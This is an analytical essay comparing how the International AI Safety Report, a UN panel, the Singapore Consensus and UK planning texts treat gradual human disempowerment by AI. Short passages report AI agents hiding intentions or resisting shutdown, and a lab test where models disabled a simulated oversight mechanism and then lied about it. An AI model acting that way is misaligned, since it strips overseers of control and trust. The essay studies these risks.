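Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that evidence on whether these measures work against AI risks is sparse. Plans for responding to cyber incidents are relatively mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage, and many measures have not been systematically evaluated. What works also depends on a community's language, location and economic circumstances. Even for the risks in the table, a government would therefore be relying largely on analogy with earlier emergencies. Funding is also small, with the Institute's grants totalling at most £4 million,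 compared with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024.

The report also describes how weakness in one system affects another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work, so flights continued to run late. In this example one failure led to another, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that successes in one system can also affect another, as when profits from automation pay for lobbying.

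Some resilience measures might speed up gradual disempowerment. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI could support government functions when human capacity is overwhelmed, and let the state operate at unprecedented scale and speed. In a pandemic that might save many lives. If the arrangement became permanent, the state would need fewer officials, and the public would find its decisions harder to follow. According to the same research, AI is likely to enable continuous democratic input. That might offset some of these effects. The research also covers the risk that governments could use AI to analyse vast amounts of data for surveillance and social control.

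### When nothing breaks

A hypothetical ministry uses AI to process business licences and keeps 400 officials who could do the work by hand. In a drill, the officials need two days to restore the service after the AI stops. A second AI system from another supplier could take over in ten minutes at a tenth of the cost, so the ministry buys it and dismisses the officials.

The ministry has become more resilient in the usual sense, because outages are shorter and recovery is cheaper. It also no longer needs anyone who can do the work. There has been no shock, and since applicants get their licences faster, few people would want the old arrangement back. Resilience requires a backup, but the backup need not be human, and as AI improves, people may become the slowest and most expensive option.

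One argument for the resilience approach is that British risk planning covers slow-building risks as well as sudden shocks. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis*, published in July 2025, was its first dedicated assessment of medium- and long-term risks. The analysis distinguishes acute risks, which require an emergency response, from chronic ones, which erode the economy, communities, the way of life or national security. The 26 chronic risks it lists include the use and capability of AI, and the dominance of global technology companies. It also advises organisations to work out how several risks might combine over 20 years or more. A planner could easily include gradual disempowerment in such an exercise, but the existence of a chronic risk category does not mean that the government has included it there.

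*AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026), a planning document that the Government Office for Science produced with the AI Security Institute and a government department, comes closer to describing gradual disempowerment, though it is not a statement of policy. It warns that AI could cause serious and potentially existential harms without government intervention, and lists "human dependence on AI" among the risks that could do significant harm even if capabilities do not improve dramatically. In one of its five scenarios, AI scores well on security, which covers whether systems remain controllable and act as intended. Yet humans are "out of the loop" for most tasks, many lose their jobs, and the profits go largely overseas. The scenario treats whether AI behaves well and whether people keep a role as separate questions, as Kulveit and colleagues do. But the summary describes the result as economic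 disruption and tension, and does not discuss whether citizens would lose influence over the state.

### What adaptation could include

The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* notes a tension between preserving a system's existing structure and transforming it. Adaptation need not mean a return to the way things were. A legislature could adapt by creating new ways for citizens to block decisions, or by giving the public a share in the income from AI. Bengio and colleagues define adaptation measures as ones that "transform societal systems to reduce vulnerability to future shocks". Rebuilding institutions fits the first half of this definition, so only the reference to shocks has to change for it to cover gradual disempowerment.

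Preserving skills and fallback capacity would help too. If the ministry had kept its 400 officials, a new government could return licensing decisions to people within days. Without them, it might need years to train replacements and would depend on the AI in the meantime. The British discussion paper of 2023 identified the growing difficulty of restoring human control as a central danger, and human fallback capacity limits that difficulty. RAND researchers call a similar idea reversibility.

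This makes resilience a useful part of a response to gradual disempowerment, provided that governments require a human fallback and fund it. A reserve of trained people would allow the public to take decisions back from AI systems, but only if somebody still wants to use the reserve and has the power to do so. Kulveit and colleagues expect the pressure to cut costs to continue, and a reserve that goes unused for ten years would be an obvious place to save money.

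### Scores on the five elements

"Partly" has the same meaning as in the earlier tables, and the scores cover only the passages discussed above.

| Text | Collective loss | Displaced participation | Systems reinforce one another | Irreversible loss | Aligning single systems is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernardi and colleagues: AI decision-makers | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
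| AI Security Institute: societal resilience | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Bengio and colleagues: resilience section | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Largely |
| Government Office for Science: AI scenarios | Partly | Largely | No | Partly | Largely |

The scores in the last column are higher than those for the laws and guidelines, because work on societal resilience assumes that safeguards on individual models will not be enough. The partial scores for mutual reinforcement are more generous. Bernardi and colleagues describe reliance on AI creating more reliance, while the Institute and the 2026 report deal with harms or failures that cascade.

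The term "resilience" implies recovery, so it fits badly with irreversible harm. Bernardi and colleagues come closest to addressing such harm when they warn that some risks may do permanent damage if they go unchecked even temporarily. Their example is labour market disruption that leads to mass dissatisfaction and then to instability, which would be harder to deal with than the first stages of automation. This is a reason to preserve human skills while organisations still employ people who have them.

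## Risks to human autonomy in the International AI Safety Report of February 2026

The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, is the first edition that could draw on Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment*, which it cites. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also separated active from passive loss of control, which the first edition had discussed together. Active loss of control has a long section of its own, while passive loss of control has a footnote, a glossary entry and some related material in a new section called "Risks to human autonomy". That section is mostly about what individuals may lose when they use AI, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* is about what humanity may lose when institutions stop needing people.

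### The footnote on passive loss of control

A footnote in the report limits section 2.2.2, on loss of control, to active scenarios. It describes passive scenarios as cases in which "broad adoption of AI systems undermines human control" because people rely too heavily on AI for decisions or other important societal functions. According to the footnote, similar scenarios are "partly discussed" in section 2.3.2, on human autonomy.

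The first edition's description started with people delegating important decisions and no longer overseeing them. The new one starts with adoption across society and includes societal functions as well as decisions, so it is closer in scale to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. But it is further from their argument in that it gives overreliance as the cause. An economy could come to depend on AI without any overreliance if the AI fully deserved its users' trust.

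The move also takes passive loss of control out of the malfunctions category, where it fitted badly. Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as risks from "widespread deployment" of highly capable AI across society and the economy. This is nearly the same as "broad adoption", so passive loss of control fits sensibly there.

Part of the passive mechanism stayed behind in section 2.2.2. According to that section, three things must be present for an active loss of control:

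- AI systems have the capabilities to undermine human control;
- they have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully;
- people deploy them where they have the access and opportunity to do harm.

A passive loss would need only something like the last of these. Bengio and colleagues explain why people might deploy AI in this way. Organisations face economic and strategic pressure, expect early adoption to give them a lasting advantage, and may cut back on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop. Bengio and colleagues mention energy grids and financial systems among the critical settings.

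This is much like the competitive pressure in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but in section 2.2.2 it matters because it could give a misaligned system an opening. The section would not cover a grid operator who, under the same pressure, handed control to a perfectly obedient system.

### From a society's influence to a person's self-rule

Section 2.3.2 defines autonomy as a capacity for self-rule, meaning people can set goals that reflect their own values and govern their actions accordingly. Bengio and colleagues divide it into three parts. Authenticity means a person's values and motives are their own and do not come from manipulation or deception. Agency is the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out one's choices. Competence, which includes understanding, planning and self-regulation, supports the other two.

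Suppose a retired teacher reads several newspapers, never uses a chatbot and votes in every election. She scores well on all three parts. If her country's government began to raise its money from AI companies and run its offices with AI, she would have as much autonomy as before but less influence, because the government would have less reason to care what she thought. Her grandson has lost autonomy, because he asks a chatbot about everything and has more or less stopped forming his own opinions. But he still has influence, because he drives a lorry in a country that needs lorry drivers, and he and his colleagues could shut down its shops by going on strike.

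The definition leaves some room for influence. Agency includes "opportunity", and the glossary's entry on human autonomy requires "meaningful options available to influence one's circumstances". This wording could support the argument that workers lose agency when employers stop needing them, because they no longer gain anything by refusing to work. That argument does not appear in Section 2.3.2, which covers declining skills, automation bias, emotional dependence, mental health and the quality of information.

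The report's glossary also defines "collective autonomy" as a group's capacity to form and act on shared beliefs, values and goals, with meaningful options to influence its circumstances. This is quite close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear humanity could lose, but Section 2.3.2 does not use the term. It refers to "individual autonomy" when introducing its subject.

Researchers have good reasons to study individual autonomy. They can test a doctor or survey a few hundred chatbot users, and psychology has established theories of autonomy to guide them. Individual autonomy also matters to politics, because a public that cannot form its own opinions can hardly steer a government. But it is only one condition of collective influence, and Kulveit and colleagues emphasise a different one.

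### Three studies of people using AI

The most widely quoted figure in the section comes from an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues, which compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after several medical centres introduced AI support. Bengio and colleagues write that the doctors' unaided ability to detect tumours had dropped by 6% after three months, without specifying whether the fall is relative or in percentage points. It is in percentage points. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of unaided examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards, a relative fall of about a fifth.

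Because the study was observational, other factors, such as differences in patients or doctors' workload, might explain part of the fall. If AI was the cause, the result supports one part of the case for passive loss of control. Hospitals that wanted to stop using AI would have less capable doctors, so stopping would be harder than it would have been at the start. The British discussion paper of 2023 described the same problem for whole economies.

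The colonoscopy study doesn't show that doctors or patients had lost influence over hospitals, which still needed doctors to perform every examination, with or without AI. The study also measured skill after only a few months, too soon to tell whether practice would restore it.

Beck and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI system. Some of the AI's suggestions were wrong, and participants were less likely to correct them when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. The finding about attitudes is a correlation, because attitudes were not randomly assigned.

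This experiment is directly relevant to human oversight, because reviewers with full authority to overrule a system can still make few corrections if each one means filling in another form. But the participants only had to label data correctly, not decide anything on behalf of a group, and an organisation could reduce the problem by making corrections easier. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a public could still change what its institutions do, even if every reviewer in them was attentive.

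Gerlich studied 666 people and found that those who used AI tools more heavily scored lower on a self-assessment of critical thinking. Cognitive offloading, the habit of leaving mental work to something or someone else, statistically accounted for much of the link. Of the three results, this is the weakest evidence that AI causes harm, because people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more, and people are not always good judges of their own thinking. Bengio and colleagues describe research on the question as nascent and call for further studies.

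Even if studies reliably found a decline in critical thinking, this would be only indirect evidence about collective influence. The decline might make voters easier to mislead, or it might leave election results and government policy unchanged. To find out, researchers would have to study institutions as well as their staff and users. They could, for example, compare hospitals that had adopted AI to different degrees, looking at how many could run for a month without it, how often staff objections changed a policy, and whether management still consulted doctors before changing a policy.

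### Jobs and wages in place of economic influence

The 2026 report separates the paper's three systems (the economy, culture and states). It covers economic matters in a separate section, 2.3.1, on labour markets.

The evidence on AI's employment effects is mixed. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no relationship between AI and overall employment, although other studies found declining employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Four months after the release of ChatGPT, the number of writing jobs on one online labour platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Another study found that demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose by 24%.

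Bengio and colleagues also report that economists disagree about the longer term. Some expect new kinds of work to replace the old. Others argue that wages and employment could fall significantly if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks, and that competitive pressure to automate may grow as computing becomes cheaper and more plentiful. Kulveit and colleagues assume much the same about AI's future capabilities. But section 2.3.1, like the first edition's section on labour markets, treats falling wages as a cause of hardship and inequality rather than as a loss of leverage.

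The two texts also treat governments and other institutions differently. According to section 2.3.1, AI's effect on workers depends partly on how institutions respond, for instance by encouraging companies to develop AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. This assumes that institutions will remain willing and able to help. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that when AI replaces workers, governments also have less reason to help them.

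Bengio and colleagues mention giving priority to AI that creates new labour-intensive tasks while it automates old ones. Researchers propose this to protect employment, but it would also keep companies dependent on people. Retraining, which has had mixed results in studies, would do so only if there were new jobs for people to fill.

### Manipulation and companions in place of culture

The report covers culture under two categories of risk. It places influence and manipulation (section 2.1.2) under malicious use, and AI companions and the quality of information under human autonomy.

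In one experiment with 8,221 participants, AI-written propaganda moved people's stated views by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda. In another, AI systems shifted people's answers to trivia questions by 17 points, while human persuaders shifted them by 9. Bengio and colleagues report limited evidence of widespread or especially effective manipulation outside the laboratory. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is AI-generated.

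These examples usually involve someone who wants to persuade someone else, which is why the section fits under malicious use. Kulveit and colleagues are at least as concerned about cultural change that no one plans. The report's best evidence for that is an experiment on biased writing assistance, very probably the same one that the British discussion paper described in 2023. The report adds that people's opinions moved 13 points towards the system's, and that fewer than 30% of them noticed the bias. Bengio and colleagues use the experiment twice, once as a case of manipulation and once as an everyday effect related to automation bias. Neither passage mentions that public opinion could shift in the same way, without any propagandist, if millions of people wrote with a few similar assistants.

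AI companions have tens of millions of users. In a survey of 404 regular users, enjoyment and curiosity were the most common reasons for continuing to use them. Some studies link heavy use to loneliness, emotional dependence and less contact with other people, while others find that companions reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment, which would be roughly a million people.

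An AI companion that relieves loneliness is good for the user's wellbeing, but its implications for the argument about culture are more ambiguous. A companion that made everyone happier would compete with human company better than one that made them ill. People would then need one another less, even though no harm would appear in studies of individual users.

The report comes closest to discussing culture as a whole when it covers information environments. AI can make medicine and science easier to understand and help people talk about divisive subjects, but it can also spread errors and tell users what they want to hear. The risk described is again that a person with poor information makes poor decisions. The section does not address whether a society's ideas and customs would still suit the people who live by them.

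### States and concentrated power

The report has no separate section on states among its systemic risks. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes that the edition reviews wider impacts on "labour markets, human autonomy and concentration of power". The table of contents lists sections on labour markets and human autonomy but none on concentration of power.

Related points appear throughout the report. AI may shift income from workers to the owners of capital. Political actors may use it to spread extremist views. Institutions may rely on AI-generated information to make decisions about people. Governments may treat AI as a strategic matter and so hesitate over safety measures that could slow domestic development. The chapter on societal resilience discusses AI in public administration, including the danger of surveillance.

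These are mostly things that a state or a powerful group might do to people, or that an institution might do because of poor information. They don't include a government ceasing to need its citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. That part of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* has the least in common with the older vocabulary of AI policy. Individual autonomy is a poor substitute for it, because citizens could have sound information, good judgement and complete freedom to complain in a state that no longer needed them.

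### "Highly speculative" effects on whole systems

Bengio and colleagues discuss effects on society in a paragraph on evidence gaps near the end of section 2.3.2. They cite *Gradual Disempowerment* for the argument that worse decision-making skills could leave people less able to oversee AI in critical sectors, and so weaken institutional accountability over time. They then cite Atoosa Kasirzadeh for the broader possibility that "individual-level disruptions to autonomy could accumulate across interconnected economic, political, and social systems" and eventually cross thresholds beyond which they affect society as a whole. They call these possibilities "highly speculative" and note that no empirical methods exist to detect or measure such effects.

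The citation shows that the report's writers used the paper, which earlier resemblances could not show. But the paper is one of more than 1,400 references, and the sections on loss of control and labour markets do not cite it. The citation supports a minor point about deskilling, on which the paper's own argument does not depend. Someone who knew the paper only from this sentence would think it was about people becoming worse at supervising machines.

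The broader possibility is closer to the paper's conclusion because it involves economic, political and social systems and the connections between them. But in the report, damage to individuals comes first and adds up to damage to society, whereas in the paper, institutions first stop needing people, and individuals' votes, work and opinions then count for less.

Where the trouble begins matters for policy. If it begins with users, it makes sense to teach AI literacy, make people more accountable for their decisions and design tasks that keep them mentally engaged. Bengio and colleagues discuss all three measures. But a hospital could do all of this so well that its doctors kept every skill and caught every error, and still need only half as many of them once AI could handle routine cases. The remaining doctors would then find it harder to resist a policy they considered bad for patients.

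One proposal in the section, the reliance drill, could address both versions. In a drill, an organisation tests whether its employees depend too heavily on AI, for instance by giving them faulty output and seeing whether they notice. A ministry could extend the idea by switching off its AI for a week to see which services it could still provide. This would measure the ministry's dependence as well as its employees' habits.

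"Highly speculative" is a fair description of the evidence, since nobody has measured how much influence a society has over its institutions, let alone how AI changes that influence. Active loss of control is also hypothetical, but Bengio and colleagues give it a full section. They state that current systems lack the capabilities for it, that experts disagree widely about its likelihood, and that policymakers have to prepare for a risk whose nature and timing are uncertain.

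Researchers can test individual capabilities that an AI system would need to escape control. In one laboratory test, models instructed to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. No comparable body of work exists yet on institutions that depend on AI, although researchers could study whether a tax office can manage without its AI or whether an automated agency responds less to complaints. The report identifies evidence gaps to guide future research, so its mention of these effects is a reason to study them, but it gives officials little to act on in the meantime.

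### Authorship and scope

The writing group included Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, as well as Kasirzadeh and Davidson, but the list of contributors does not show who wrote which section. According to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual in the writing group. The chair had ultimate responsibility for it. Outside specialists, senior advisers, companies, civil society organisations and a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international bodies also commented on drafts. Douglas and Duvenaud may have written the passage on accumulated effects, asked for a stronger one or had nothing to do with it.

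In his foreword, Yoshua Bengio explains why the report's overall scope became narrower. He writes that after extensive consultation the team decided to concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, he argues, and a narrower report would complement other work, including that of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The 2026 edition therefore leaves out bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, which the first edition covered.

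Neither reason applies specifically to passive loss of control. The first, if anything, favours covering it, since few subjects in the report are more uncertain. The focus on the frontier is a better reason for leaving it out, because dependence on AI may grow fastest once capable systems are cheap and common, but the same could be said of companions and automation bias, which the report covers. The footnote gives no reason for limiting the section to active scenarios.

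### Scores on the five elements

"Partly" means the same as in the earlier tables. The passage on accumulated effects has its own row because it differs so much from the rest of section 2.3.2.

| Part of the 2026 report | Collective loss | Displaced participation | Systems reinforce one another | Irreversible loss | Aligning single systems is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control (2.2.2) | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
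| Labour markets (2.3.1) | Partly | Largely | No | No | Partly |
| Human autonomy (2.3.2), apart from the passage below | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Accumulated effects (end of 2.3.2) | Largely | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

The report covers collective and irreversible loss most clearly in its section on loss of control, where AI systems undermine human control and the worst outcomes include the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. Displaced participation is clearest in the section on labour markets, where the losses are jobs and pay. The report contains more of the elements of gradual disempowerment than any earlier official text in this history, but it does not combine them, and it lacks the paper's account of why employment gives people influence.

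### What reached the summaries

Few officials or company lawyers will read all of a report with more than 1,400 references. The summaries they are more likely to read leave out most of what remained of the argument about collective effects. The report's own executive summary describes the risk to autonomy as an effect on "people's ability to make informed choices and act on them". It mentions critical thinking, automation bias and AI companions, but not the possible effects on whole systems.

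Two lawyers writing on Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, describe systemic risks as broader harms to society from widespread deployment. But under human autonomy they mention only skills and overreliance, and they put companions under a separate heading. They also repeat the colonoscopy result, writing that detection was 6% lower after several months of performing the procedure with AI assistance, but they don't explain that this result concerns examinations without AI. A reader could think that the AI itself made doctors miss more growths.

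*New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, an article in the trade magazine Security Management, correctly presents systemic risks as risks to the workforce and to human autonomy. It also repeats the point that AI can affect people's skills, beliefs and decisions. Its paragraph on loss of control covers only AI systems that operate beyond anyone's control, and it mentions that misaligned goals make this more likely. Neither summary mentions that the report distinguishes active from passive loss of control.

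The Australian government's page about the report by Bengio and colleagues, last updated in June 2026, is shorter still. It gives one example for each category of risk: cyberattacks for malicious use, misleading information for malfunctions, and "labour market risks" for systemic risks. It mentions neither human autonomy nor loss of control. An official who relied on it would probably look for systemic risk in employment statistics, where the national studies from Denmark and the United States had so far found no overall effect.

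## United Nations, Singapore and other official texts since July 2026

Two international groups of experts, a United Nations panel and a group convened by Singapore, published reports on AI in July 2026. The UN panel described several ways countries, workers and voters might lose influence, but it covered them in separate chapters and did not use the phrase "gradual disempowerment" in its main text. The Singapore group used the phrase and put it under loss of control. It also cited Kulveit and colleagues for their central claim, whereas the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 had cited them for a smaller point about declining skills.

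### What the United Nations panel is

The UN General Assembly created the Independent Scientific Panel in 2025 to regularly assess the science of AI. Secretary-General António Guterres introduced it on 1 July as a group of 40 people from around the world, in remarks published as the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who chaired both International AI Safety Reports, and the journalist Maria Ressa.

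The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) calls its first report preliminary and plans to update it. Members serve in a personal capacity and broadly agree with the findings, but the report does not represent the views of the UN or any government. The panel's mandate, which excludes military uses of AI, is to inform policy without prescribing it.

Guterres came closer to the collective claim than the panel did. UN News (2026) paraphrases him as warning that governments and the public will lose influence over what happens if AI keeps advancing and countries don't agree on common rules. But Guterres attributed the loss to a lack of rules, and urged governments not to wait. Kulveit and colleagues are less confident that governments would act for the public, because they expect AI to weaken governments' reasons for doing so.

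### Countries that depend on other countries' AI

The panel's fullest account of lost influence is about countries. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. Citing a UN trade body, the panel adds that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. A country that relies on foreign models and cloud services can use AI, but it has little practical say over standards, safeguards or how well the AI suits local needs, and its supplier could threaten to cut off access.

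The panel therefore thinks that countries increasingly need AI computing within their borders for their "autonomy, leverage and national security". Leverage is also central to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, but they mean the leverage people have over institutions. In the panel's account one country's loss is usually another's gain, so humanity as a whole might lose nothing. A country could regain its autonomy in the panel's sense by building its own data centres and models, while its employers and ministries used those models to replace its citizens.

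"Autonomy" has other meanings in the same report. The panel lists worker autonomy as a feature of a good job, and it describes AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, as gaining autonomy. The word also appears in the title of section 3.6, "Cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety", but not in the section's text. That section covers neglected languages, risks to children, AI companions and the use of chatbots for mental health. "Dependency" there means a user's dependency on an AI companion.

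The section discusses culture in more collective terms. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and optimise models for only a small fraction of them. The panel argues that the models carry English-speaking and global North assumptions that can marginalise most of the world's population, and that fixing this means changing who develops, owns and governs AI. Here some cultures lose influence to other human cultures, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry that machines will take over the making of culture everywhere, including in English.

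### Public opinion and the state

Section 3.5, on human rights, information and democracy, describes harm to the public as a whole. Its main concept is "epistemic erosion", a gradual weakening of people's collective ability to tell truth from falsehood. The panel also describes "synthetic consensus", in which AI-generated content creates a false appearance of broad public agreement. It considers epistemic erosion, concentrated power and the loss of a shared reality fundamental threats to democratic society.

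Most of the panel's examples involve deliberate deception, such as calls that used a clone of a head of state's voice to urge people not to vote in a primary election. But the panel also blames algorithms that promote polarising and emotional posts to keep people engaged, which can affect politics even if no one intends it. The panel therefore wants regulators to look beyond individual posts to how platforms select, target and amplify content.

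One finding in the section suggests how a loss of influence in one area could cause a loss in another. A study across 37 countries found that language models rate countries with tighter media control more favourably. The panel suggests that state control of the media may shape the models' answers through their training data. If so, the process could feed itself:

- a government controls its press;
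- developers train models on what the press publishes;
- citizens who ask the models about the government get flattering answers;
- the government gains another reason to control the press.

This is the clearest case of mutual reinforcement in the report, and the panel notes that states now have more reason to use media control to shape what the models write. But the rulers in this example gain power over the public, whereas Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual disempowerment would eventually take power from rulers too.

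### When wages no longer fund the state

The UN panel also mentions taxation, which Kulveit and colleagues use as their clearest example. It notes that a shift of production from labour to capital "may also raise fiscal concerns in countries that rely on taxing labour". In one full-automation scenario the panel cites, output rises about tenfold, real wages fall sharply, and labour's share of income drops from around 60% towards zero once machines do more than about 80% of tasks. This is at the extreme end of the forecasts in the report. In the most conservative, AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years.

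A calculation shows how the panel's concern differs from the one in the paper. Suppose a country has an income of 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners of capital 40. The government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 10%, so it collects 18 from workers and 4 from owners. If income then rises to 1,000 but workers earn only 10 of it, the government collects 3 from workers and 99 from owners at the same tax rates.

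| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from wages | 18 | 3 |
| Tax from capital income | 4 | 99 |
| Total revenue | 22 | 102 |
| Workers' share of revenue | 82% | 3% |

This government's revenue has more than quadrupled, so it has no fiscal problem and could pay for excellent schools and hospitals. But it used to get most of its money from its workers and now hardly needs them, which is what worries Kulveit and colleagues. A country that could not tax capital would have the problem the panel describes, because its revenue would fall from 18 to 3. If it then found a way to tax AI profits, it would end up in the same position as the richer country.

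The panel lists fiscal capacity among the subjects that may need deeper study, and asks what would happen to taxes on labour income if the gains from AI went to capital. It does not ask whether governments would then treat their citizens differently. Studying that would require political scientists as well as economists, and they could start with the evidence on states that depend on oil revenue.

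### Human reviewers and the panel's evidence gaps

The panel's account of loss of control is mostly about AI agents that hide their intentions or resist shutdown. Its discussion of human oversight is more relevant to gradual disempowerment. The panel points out that adding a human reviewer, even at every step, does not automatically improve results. It recommends using people where a task is very uncertain, depends heavily on context or requires ethical judgement, or where no one can "yet" verify the work automatically.

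This advice is sensible for an organisation that wants to use its staff well. But the "yet" implies that people will have less to do as automatic checking improves. An agency that followed the advice for twenty years might have no reviewers left in most of its work, and could justify each step by its results.

Countries usually measure their capacity to govern AI by counting investments, training programmes and institutions. In its section on governance, the panel argues that AI itself also affects this capacity, through its effects on skills and through overreliance. A regulator whose staff rely on AI for their analysis may thus become worse at regulating AI. This is close to Kulveit and colleagues' argument that gradual disempowerment damages the means of correcting it, although the panel is concerned with lost skills rather than lost leverage.

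The last of the panel's seven evidence gaps concerns individual and collective effects. The panel reports that researchers poorly understand how individuals' interactions with AI affect society, including civic participation and social cohesion. Existing studies provide "snapshots" and miss "the cumulative trajectory".

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 had called similar effects on society "highly speculative". The panel's wording is more useful to a funder because it implies following the same people or institutions for years. But both reports start with individual users. Researchers who followed the panel's suggestion might track changes in how chatbot users vote. They could easily overlook a ministry that had replaced its clerks with AI, since the clerks could lose their influence over the ministry without ever using a chatbot.

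The panel plans shorter reports on subjects such as the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. The list is open-ended, so the panel could add a report on collective influence.

### The Singapore Consensus and its authors

Singapore's government organised scientific meetings on AI safety in April 2025 and May 2026, and each produced a list of research priorities known as the Singapore Consensus. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the first meeting, which produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) produced the second edition after a meeting of similar size, with participants from 13 countries.

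Bengio was on the steering committee, and one of the three lead writers was Sören Mindermann, who had been scientific lead of the first International AI Safety Report. Contributors included staff of the EU's AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute, the Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes and India's IT ministry, as well as people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Huawei. The document has some official weight because of their participation, but it binds no government or company. It describes itself as "not a policy document", and its contributors did not all agree on how to rank the priorities.

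*Gradual Disempowerment* has no authors on the list of contributors, but two of them were in the writing group for the February report. The Singapore citations are therefore better evidence that other researchers found the idea useful, though Bengio and Mindermann certainly knew of it from their earlier work.

The 2026 edition gives a separate chapter to societal resilience, which the 2025 edition had treated as part of control. It also lists research on "systemic loss of control risks" among its updates. A passage on institutions for AI agents names gradual disempowerment as a danger. That passage must be new, at least in its present form, because it cites work from December 2025 and 2026.

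### Gradual disempowerment as a loss of control

Section 1.4 of the 2026 Singapore Consensus defines loss of control much as the first International AI Safety Report did, and explicitly includes passively ceding control. The definition again covers both active and passive loss of control, which the February report had separated.

The section then describes several ways control could be lost. AI systems might undermine it, or people might deliberately release highly independent agents that spread across the internet. Control could also be lost gradually as AI systems acquire "more economic, cultural, and governmental influence". Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite Kulveit and colleagues for this last possibility, and recommend research on how gradual disempowerment works and discussion among scientists and policymakers about how to keep "meaningful human control over institutions".

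The word "institutions" makes the Singapore wording much broader than earlier texts. The EU's Code of Practice and the first International AI Safety Report were about losing control of models or AI systems. The Singapore wording also covers a public that loses control of its ministries, and it names the economy, culture and government together, as the paper does.

But the passage is only two sentences long, and it describes AI systems gaining influence without explaining why people lose theirs. In the paper, people lose influence because institutions stop needing them. Without that explanation, a reader could easily mistake gradual disempowerment for a slow takeover by AI systems. The section also refers to "loss of control events", an odd term for something that might take decades and have no identifiable beginning.

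Placing the claim under loss of control has clear advantages over placing it under human autonomy. Loss of control is defined as leaving people no clear way to regain control, so the definition includes irreversibility. This placement also presents disempowerment as a loss for society, which a study of individual users cannot capture, and groups it with risks that governments and AI companies already treat as potentially catastrophic.

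The disadvantage is that the tests researchers then run may miss the displacement of people. Section 1.4 recommends testing whether AI systems can copy themselves, resist shutdown or improve their own software, and how readily they use these abilities. If a model could do none of these things, evaluators would rightly report a low risk of active loss of control. But employers would trust such a model with more of their work, so it could displace people faster.

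### Measures that could reach institutions

Other parts of the Consensus propose more suitable methods, though most of them are for different purposes. Section 1.2 recommends studying how AI interacts with social, economic and political structures, because tests of individual systems may miss the resulting risks. Section 1.3 calls for research on AI's effects on labour, inequality and market concentration, and describes such work as greatly underemphasised. Researchers could build on both to study human influence, but neither section addresses whether people are losing it.

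The most promising measurements concern AI companies. Many of these companies now use their own models to write software, run experiments and check the safety of other models. The 2026 Consensus warns that this makes it harder for them to understand how their own oversight works. This is close to passive loss of control, and it is happening in the organisations that know most about AI. The Consensus proposes that researchers track how much of a company's research spending goes to capital, how research effort is divided between people and AI, and whether automated safety work is keeping up with automated capabilities work.

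The first two measures could be used almost unchanged elsewhere. A national broadcaster might spend 80% of its newsroom budget on journalists and 20% on technology. Five years later, those proportions might be reversed, with AI choosing and writing most of the news. This change would show up in the budget but not in an evaluation of the model. Researchers could compare broadcasters, tax offices and banks in this way to see whether they were changing together.

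The figures would still need careful interpretation. A broadcaster might spend less on journalists because AI had taken over transcription, while editors still made every important decision. To learn whether people had lost influence, researchers would also have to find out who decided what to cover and whether the broadcaster could keep operating if its remaining journalists walked out.

### Rules for a market of AI agents

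In Section 4.3, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues expect AI agents to play a growing part in the economy, and call for institutions that would help to avoid "gradual human disempowerment due to AI economic competition and cultural displacement". They suggest adapting markets to AI participants, creating systems of reputation, mediation and contracts for agents, and setting up bodies to give guidance on acceptable AI behaviour.

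These proposals are meant to make agents trustworthy and cooperative, and they could prevent a good deal of harm. In freight, for example, AI agents might book lorries for shippers and haulage companies. A reputation system would expose agents that broke agreements, and a mediator could settle disputes. But if the system made the market more honest and efficient, shippers would have even less reason to employ human brokers, and the brokers would lose their place in it.

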